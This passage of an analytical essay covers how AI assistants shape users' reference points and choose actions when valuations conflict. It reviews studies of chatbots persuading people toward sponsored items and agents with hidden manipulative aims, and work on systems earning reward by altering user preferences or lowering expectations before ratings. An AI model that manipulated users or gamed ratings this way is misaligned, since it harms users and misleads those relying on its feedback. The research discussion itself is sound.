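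Their result for investments is unclear. They report no status quo effect, but in their printed counts, 74% of people chose a moderate-risk investment when they already held it and only 22% when they held a high-risk one. That would be the largest of the three effects, unless the figures for one group were swapped in the table. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) also found effects of wording in similar conversations with 1,648 people. A mentally demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of the biases, although it had made no significant difference among the 1,100 people.

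Forecasts can change choices too. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a person can give up a sure gain in the hope that a predictor foresaw this and left a larger prize. People gave up the sure gain in 26.7% of cases when told that an AI had predicted their choice, 36.6% when the predictor was a human expert, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Giving up the sure gain may be sensible for someone who trusts the predictor, so the result shows that forecasts affect decisions but not that they move a reference point.

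An assistant can do more than set a default if it is told to promote particular options. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The figure was similar, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, it rose to 61.2%. Labelling the books as sponsored did not reduce this significantly (55.5%).

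The chatbot's most effective techniques seem to have been warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Both make the promoted book look better by lowering people's opinion of the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot created real conviction, because people it had persuaded were as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered $1 instead. But only about a third of people in any group kept the book, so most people valued their choice at less than a dollar. The chatbot might have had less success with a choice they cared about.

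Ratings may fail to reveal this kind of influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which some AI agents had a hidden aim of steering people towards harmful options. In hypothetical emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with someone, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative agents, compared with 13% with a neutral agent. Yet 86% of people who talked to the simpler of the two manipulative agents found it helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one.

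### Whose evaluation should count

If a system can change how a person evaluates outcomes, its developers have to decide which evaluation it should try to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this by adding a variable for the person's cognitive state to the standard model of decisions over time. This state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change it, and each state has its own reward function. Expecting 60 and expecting 30 would be two such states, and their reward functions would give the same outcome different scores.

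They compare eight possible objectives, and find a serious fault in each.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end, applied to everything before it | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Locks in old preferences |
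| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The view at each moment, provided the AI leaves its development unchanged | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person's view of the next step only | Can reward quick tricks and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
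| Unambiguous desirability | Every view the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but once converted he would rate each later one at +100. Converting him is worthwhile from the third step under real-time reward, and immediately under final reward, because final reward counts only the converted Bob's opinion. Carroll and colleagues regard recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning as close to real-time reward, and standard RLHF as close to final reward, since annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

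Serving Bob's initial view would protect him, but this approach fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he became one. An AI that served his initial view would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was. Similarly, if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one.

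Both real-time and final reward would give the system 50 points for lowering the user's expectation from 60 to 30. Initial reward would not, because it uses the original expectation of 60, under which the outcome scores 0 whatever the user later comes to believe. But if the user lowers the expectation to 30 for good reasons, a system using initial reward would still value each extra dollar below 60 at 3 points, although the user now values each dollar above 30 at 2. It would therefore put too much effort into preventing a disappointment the user no longer feels.

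Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, that if the system plans far enough ahead, influence is optimal when it raises the long-run average of real-time reward. Shorter planning removes slow forms of influence but leaves quick ones. Clickbait gets attention now but loses trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. Shorter planning also leaves in place remarks that lower the user's expectations just before they give a rating.

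Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious objective. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other policy beats under all of those reward functions. Any exposure to conspiracies is good under one of Bob's two views and bad under the other, so the AI must leave him alone. The same would happen wherever a person's possible views conflict sharply, so a tutor or therapist held to this rule might never act.

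In the expectation example, this objective removes the reward for lowering hopes but doesn't forbid lowering them. The outcome is still worth 40, so it scores 0 for someone who expects 60 and 50 for someone who expects 30, whether or not the system has moved the user from one expectation to the other. Inaction is also hard to define for an assistant. When a user asks what a ticket will sell for, if the assistant refuses to answer, the user is left with whatever figure they last saw in an advertisement.

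### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should govern how preferences form instead of trying to leave them untouched, since any system that people use for long will change them. They think unambiguous desirability is too conservative for this reason. Their model separates what the AI does from how it presents information and asks questions, so that designers answer for the presentation as well. The system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

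- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement** requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not reject what happened.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids increasing the factual errors on which preferences depend.
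- **Empowerment** favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

In the expectation example, suppose the baseline expectation is 60 and the system may not move it by more than 10. The system can still raise the score from 0 to 20 by lowering the expectation to 50. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump within that distance.

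Epistemic integrity, which seems the natural protection against false forecasts, still permits some of them because, as written, it requires only that the user's errors don't grow. If a user expects 60 when the truth is 40, the system could lower the expectation to 20. The error would still be 20, but in the opposite direction, and the outcome would then score 60. Looking back, the user would be pleasantly surprised and would probably endorse the result. Requiring forecasts to be as accurate as the system can make them would prevent this.

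Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and leave the baselines, distances and limits for others to choose. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when the person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. The estimate of well-being is also a problem, because it comes from behaviour and feedback that the system has influenced.

### Where setting expectations becomes manipulation

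There is a good case for letting assistants set expectations. They can't avoid doing so, because any answer to "How much will I get for this?" gives the user a figure to compare with the result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that an assistant should avoid surprising its user and should check in at key points to manage expectations. In the example, an honest forecast of $40 raises the score from 0 to 40. If disappointment really hurts, avoiding it is a benefit in itself, and the user can also make better plans. An assistant that withheld the forecast to avoid influencing the user would leave them counting on $60 they weren't going to get.

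The opposing case is that expectations guide decisions as well as feelings. If an assistant predicts that a ticket will sell for $30, a user who believes it will gladly accept $40 and stop looking, even if another buyer would have paid $60. The low forecast costs the user $20 and earns the assistant a better rating. It also hides the problem, because a satisfied user doesn't complain. Inflated expectations can do similar harm before people start using a product. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) finds that labelling a product as AI-assisted can raise expectations without any benefit in use, and argues that this undermines people's ability to choose their tools.

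Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which gives reasons openly, from manipulation, which works covertly towards a hidden aim. In the e-book experiment, the sponsored labels disclosed the aim but hardly changed what people chose, so openness alone doesn't protect them.

For forecasts, accuracy is a better dividing line, because a developer can compare what an assistant predicted with what happened. Forecasting 40 when the outcome is 40 is acceptable even though it improves the rating, but habitually forecasting 30 is not. The comparison has to cover the whole impression the user receives. The e-book chatbot seldom invented facts, and most of its effect came from what it emphasised. An assistant could likewise lower a seller's hopes with true stories if it mentioned only tickets that sold cheaply.

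Developers have no true value against which to check a default or a free trial. Some setting must apply when the user doesn't choose, and people who start with it may come to prefer it. Developers can at least avoid choosing a setting because it produces the most renewals or the highest ratings, since starting people with a setting can inflate both. They could instead ask people who have used both settings which one they would want a newcomer to start with.

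## Choosing an action when frames disagree

Even if an assistant makes only accurate forecasts and has done nothing to move its user's reference point, it still has to respond to the $60 offer. In their answers, the user valued the ticket at $80 when selling, $40 when choosing and $20 when buying. The assistant needs a rule for acting on these conflicting values, or a reason to leave the decision to the user.

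### Rules for the $60 offer

An assistant that follows the unanimity standard, which Bernheim and Rangel use to assess welfare, acts only when every frame supports the same action. It sells the ticket for more than $80 and refuses offers below $20. Between those prices the frames disagree, but the assistant still has to decide, because ignoring an offer has the same result as refusing it. If it defaults to the status quo, it keeps a ticket the user owns unless the offer exceeds $80, and buys one for a user without a ticket only if the price is below $20. These are the user's own selling and buying prices, so this seemingly neutral rule reproduces the entire endowment effect.

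Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argues that such behaviour is consistent with self-interest for people with incomplete preferences, who rank neither the ticket nor the $60 above the other. This is a good defence of the fallback when the user has no ranking to discover, but it doesn't cover Ana, who wrongly expects to miss the ticket once it's gone.

The unanimity rule also takes no account of how far the frames disagree. At an offer of $79, selling costs the user $1 by the seller's valuation and gains them $59 by the buyer's. The rule treats this offer the same as one of $21, where the loss is $59 and the gain is $1. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, similarly object that making group decisions using only the rankings everyone shares discards information about how strongly people feel.

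The assistant could instead judge each action by its worst case. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) uses this rule in Cautious Utility, one of the rival explanations of the endowment effect. If an item's value could be anywhere from $20 to $80, the rule gives a selling price of $80 and a buying price of $20.

However, this result depends on whether the assistant evaluates changes or final outcomes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues evaluate changes from a reference point, so the assistant refuses to sell the ticket for $60 because the user could lose $20 if it is worth $80. An assistant that evaluates final outcomes would compare a certain $60 with a ticket that may be worth only $20, and would sell. The lowest acceptable price is $80 under the first method and $20 under the second, so the developer has chosen a reference point for the user without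 asking.

Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to programs whose designers know only a range for each reward. The regret of an action is how much better the best available action would have been under the same valuation. Moving the starting point changes the score of both actions by the same amount, so it doesn't change their regret. If the ticket is worth $80, selling it for $60 has a regret of $20. If it is worth $20, keeping it has a regret of $40. The largest regret is smaller for selling, so the assistant sells. Whichever valuation in the range is right, selling for $60 falls short of the best action by at most $20. For an offer of p dollars, the largest regret is 80 − p for selling and p − 20 for keeping, so the assistant sells if the offer is above $50.

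The guarantee depends on the range being right. The buyer's $20 arguably doesn't belong in it, because it reflects a reluctance to spend money and this user isn't buying anything. Without it, the range runs from $40 to $80 and the threshold rises to $60, which leaves the assistant indifferent. If the $20 stayed in and another way of asking produced a value of $120, the threshold would be $70 and the assistant would refuse. Whoever decides which frames to include therefore has a large influence on the price the assistant will accept.

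Regan and Boutilier narrow the range with yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is at least some amount. For example, an assistant could ask whether the ticket is worth at least $60. The user would say yes as an owner and no as a chooser, and no single value fits both answers. The method works for a different problem, in which people have a stable value but can't state it precisely.

The remaining rule uses the normative weight π, which Reck and Seibold treat as an explicit moral judgment. The lowest acceptable offer is 40 + 40π dollars, so the assistant sells for $60 if π is below 0.5. It accepts any offer above $80 and rejects any offer below $40 whatever the value of π, which leaves a narrower range unsettled than unanimity does. The regret rule's threshold of $50 corresponds to a π of 0.25, although a developer who used that rule would not have chosen a value for π.

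| Rule | Sells if the offer is above | Decision at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, otherwise status quo | $80 | Keep |
| Worst case, counted from owning the ticket | $80 | Keep |
| Worst case, counted by final outcomes | $20 | Sell |
| Smallest maximum regret, $20 to $80 | $50 | Sell |
| Smallest maximum regret, $40 to $80 | $60 | Either |
| Normative weight π | $40 + $40π | Sell if π is below 0.5 |

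### What each mistake costs

The weight can also represent uncertainty about the user. If the user has probability q of being like Ben, who really would suffer from the loss, and is otherwise like Ana, then selling for $60 has an expected benefit of 20 − 40q dollars, which is the earlier formula with q in place of π.

Selling Ben's ticket for p dollars costs him 80 − p, and refusing the same offer on Ana's behalf costs her p − 40. At $60, either mistake costs $20. At $75, a wrong sale costs $5 and a wrong refusal costs $35, so the assistant should sell unless the probability that the user is like Ben is above 87.5%. At $45, a wrong sale costs $35 and a wrong refusal costs $5, so it should sell only if that probability is below 12.5%.

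A user whose assistant mistakenly sells their ticket will probably complain, but a user whose assistant turns down a good offer may never hear about the offer. A developer who learned mainly from complaints would therefore make the assistant too reluctant to sell.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market of this sort. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, in less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell and buy and at what prices. AI agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without checking any of them with the owners, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend for real use. People gave selling prices for things they owned and buying prices for things they didn't, so agents that treated these prices as limits would have carried any endowment effect into the market.

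Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they answered the survey before they handed anything over, so their answers can't show whether they missed what they had sold. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to the quality of the deals. The researchers ran several versions of the market, including two that mixed weaker and stronger models. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average. Yet of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

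### When to ask the user

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* argues that an agent can act on what users want only if it knows when to stop and ask. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that keep a memory of their users' preferences, gives a condition for this. The agent should ask when

e > κ + ε,

where e is its chance of acting wrongly without asking, κ is the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong.

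Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to resemble Ana or Ben, and that the user's answer would be right 80% of the time. Then e is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so asking is worthwhile if κ is below 0.3. A mistake costs $20 either way at this offer, so the assistant should ask if the interruption costs the user less than $6. If the assistant were already 90% sure that the user resembled Ana, e would be 0.1, and it should not ask even if asking were free, because the answer would be less reliable than its own guess.

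In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general rule that accounts for unequal stakes. Their agent, a language model, assigns probabilities to the things its user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, works out which action it would take after each, and calculates how much better the result would be on average than acting now. It asks the best question if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

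The rule can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose that offers for tickets are spread evenly between nothing and $100, that an interruption costs the user $4, and that the user is again equally likely to be like Ana or Ben. An assistant that asked whenever the three prices disagreed would ask about 60% of offers. If the user's answers are perfectly reliable, asking is worth the interruption only for offers between $48 and $72, or 24% of offers, and if they are right 80% of the time, only for offers between $56 and $64, or 8%. In the employees' market, requiring both sides to approve each deal would have meant between five and six questions per person, which seems a small burden for ensuring consent.

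Interruptions also disrupt people more at some times than at others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people's performance on a task depends on when they are interrupted, and that they need time to recover. An assistant could save its questions about tickets for the evening if the offers would still be open then.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer may be unreliable. *CAPTURE* proves that asking can help but gives no evidence of how accurate real answers are. Dong and colleagues score their agents against a known diagnosis, product or reward function, so their tests show that questions help when there is a fixed answer to find. The ticket's owner, however, gives different answers depending on the question.

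The best question probably shows the user both frames. The assistant could point out that the user has refused $60 for the ticket but would take $60 over a ticket if they had neither, and ask whether they would still miss the ticket a week after selling it. The question is about the cause of the gap, which no price can reveal. Ana might realise she wouldn't miss it, and Ben could explain that he would.

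The question takes longer to read and answer than a simple offer, and the order of the two frames may affect the reply. Bernheim and Rangel's objection also applies, since the reply is itself a choice made in a frame. A developer could check how much this matters by varying the order at random and asking some sellers a month later how they felt. Until then, the 80% in the example is only an assumption.

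### Reversible actions and advance instructions

An assistant that can't ask could prefer the action that is easier to undo. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that is told to organise someone's files and deletes what it takes to be duplicates. If the agent had moved those files to a separate folder instead, the user could have restored any it had misjudged.

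A mistake about the ticket costs the user no more than it would cost to undo. Suppose a replacement ticket costs $70 and another buyer would pay $55 tomorrow. If the assistant wrongly sells Ben's ticket, he can replace it and lose $10 instead of $20. If it wrongly refuses to sell Ana's, she can sell tomorrow and lose $5. The assistant should sell today only if the chance that the user is like Ben is below one third, compared with one half when neither mistake could be undone.

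An assistant that prefers reversible actions will therefore tend to favour keeping things, which can amount to following the status quo rule. This preference is reasonable while there is still time for other buyers to appear. By the afternoon of the concert, refusing an offer may be as final as accepting one, and the assistant would be wrong to still treat keeping the ticket as the reversible option. Buying a replacement also doesn't undo a sale if the original was a gift with sentimental value.

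Selling is likely to raise this problem more often than agents' other work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences, such as sending a message to an outside recipient. Accepting an offer for a ticket means sending such a message. The same research found that as tasks became more complex, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

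Users could also choose in advance which frame the assistant should use. One user might tell it to treat tickets as if the user were choosing afresh, in which case it would set π to 0 and accept the $60. Another might tell it never to sell below the owner's price. A single instruction can cover years of offers, and users can make exceptions for gifts or heirlooms.

But a mistaken instruction repeats its error, which would cost $200 over ten sales like this one. Asking once instead of ten times saves nine interruptions, or $36 at $4 each. If the user would answer each separate question correctly, the instruction is better only if its chance of being wrong is below 18%. Giving the instruction also requires users to predict how they will feel about losing things, which Ana gets wrong, so an assistant should bring it up again after the first few sales.

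### Norms and axioms instead of preferences

All these rules are meant to serve the user's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the target, because people construct them from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences would then serve only as evidence of what matters to someone. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. For other systems, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance.

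In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When two options seem incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't claim to know which is better. An assistant that followed these standards would report the $60 offer, explain what similar tickets sell for, and let the user decide, without needing to know what the ticket was worth.

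This is a good answer for a user who wants to make the decision. It helps less once the user has told the assistant to sell if it gets a decent offer, because the assistant must then judge what counts as decent, and the $80 and the $40 are still its best evidence.

People may also disagree about the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that people will agree more easily on norms than on a ranking of every outcome. When a system has little effect on anyone but its user, as seems true of most ticket sales, each user can have an assistant that follows their own standards.

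Rodemann and colleagues would instead build axioms of rationality into a system before deployment. They argue that people are fairly good at recognising sensible axioms but bad at following them. Many people who accept transitivity violate it when they face a large number of options, and Rodemann and colleagues attribute this to losing track rather than to a considered choice. One method they describe keeps the system from copying these mistakes by working out which preferences between pairs of options follow from each new answer, and never asking about those pairs. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the system records A over C without asking.

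The method guarantees a consistent ranking, but that ranking may be wrong. In the earlier swaps, a ticket beat a voucher, a voucher beat a book and a book beat a ticket. A system that asked the first two questions would put the ticket at the top and never discover the conflict. One that began with the second and third would put the ticket at the bottom. An axiom that ownership must not affect value has the same weakness as the invariance penalty, because it doesn't determine what the value is. Ben would also reject this axiom after careful thought, so the argument that people violate their own principles by accident doesn't apply to him.

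To support their case, Rodemann and colleagues compared two ways of generating text from the same language model. The first method scored higher on a measure based on the stated principles of coherence and variety, and the second scored higher on similarity to human writing. Human judges chose the first method's text as more coherent 66% of the time. This shows that imitating people can produce text that people like less. But the experiment used human preferences to decide which measure was better, so it can't show that stated principles make those preferences unnecessary.

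Choosing norms or axioms also requires asking people, and the wording of the questions may affect the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgments about good assistance, and Rodemann and colleagues rely on widely accepted axioms. Suppose an offer to buy a user's property is about to expire and the user can't be reached. A developer could ask people whether an assistant may sell a user's property without permission, or whether it may let a good offer lapse. Many people might say no to both, although the assistant has to do one or the other.

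This objection weakens the case for norms but doesn't defeat it. A developer needs far fewer norms than preferences, so people can see both wordings of each norm and discuss it at length. That should reduce the effect of the frame, though neither proposal includes a test of how much.

### Which rule suits which decision

Ownership rights should come first. If the user hasn't authorised a sale, the assistant should keep the ticket and report the offer, even at $85, because the decision belongs to the user. This would hold even if the ticket were worth only $40. Defaulting to the status quo is defensible here as a rule about permission, but it is much harder to defend for an assistant that already has permission to trade, such as one that manages a company's spare parts, which nobody will miss.

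Once the user has given permission, the assistant should look for the cause of the gap. If the user asks for $80 only because similar tickets sell for $80, the assistant should list the ticket at that price before accepting $60. If the user is unsure how good the concert will be, a recording of the band may help more than another question about money. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite evidence that information about an object's value can shrink or eliminate the gap. Good evidence that the user overestimates how much they will miss things supports the chooser's $40, while good evidence that they have had lasting regret after past sales supports the owner's $80.

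Often there is no such evidence, and the choice of rule then depends on the stakes. If the same prices were in thousands of dollars, a mistake would cost $20,000 and almost any informative question would be worth asking. For small and frequent sales, a developer can reasonably pick a value of π and let users change it. Users need that control because the errors don't average out for any one person, and if π is set too low, Ben loses $20 on every ticket.

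The regret rule is most useful for a single decision when the assistant has permission to sell, can't reach the user and doesn't know why the prices differ. Accepting $60 is then defensible if the developer counts the buyer's price as relevant, because the user could lose at most $20 by accepting but $40 by refusing. If the buyer's price doesn't count, the two options tie under the rule, and the assistant should keep the ticket if another buyer is likely to appear before the concert.
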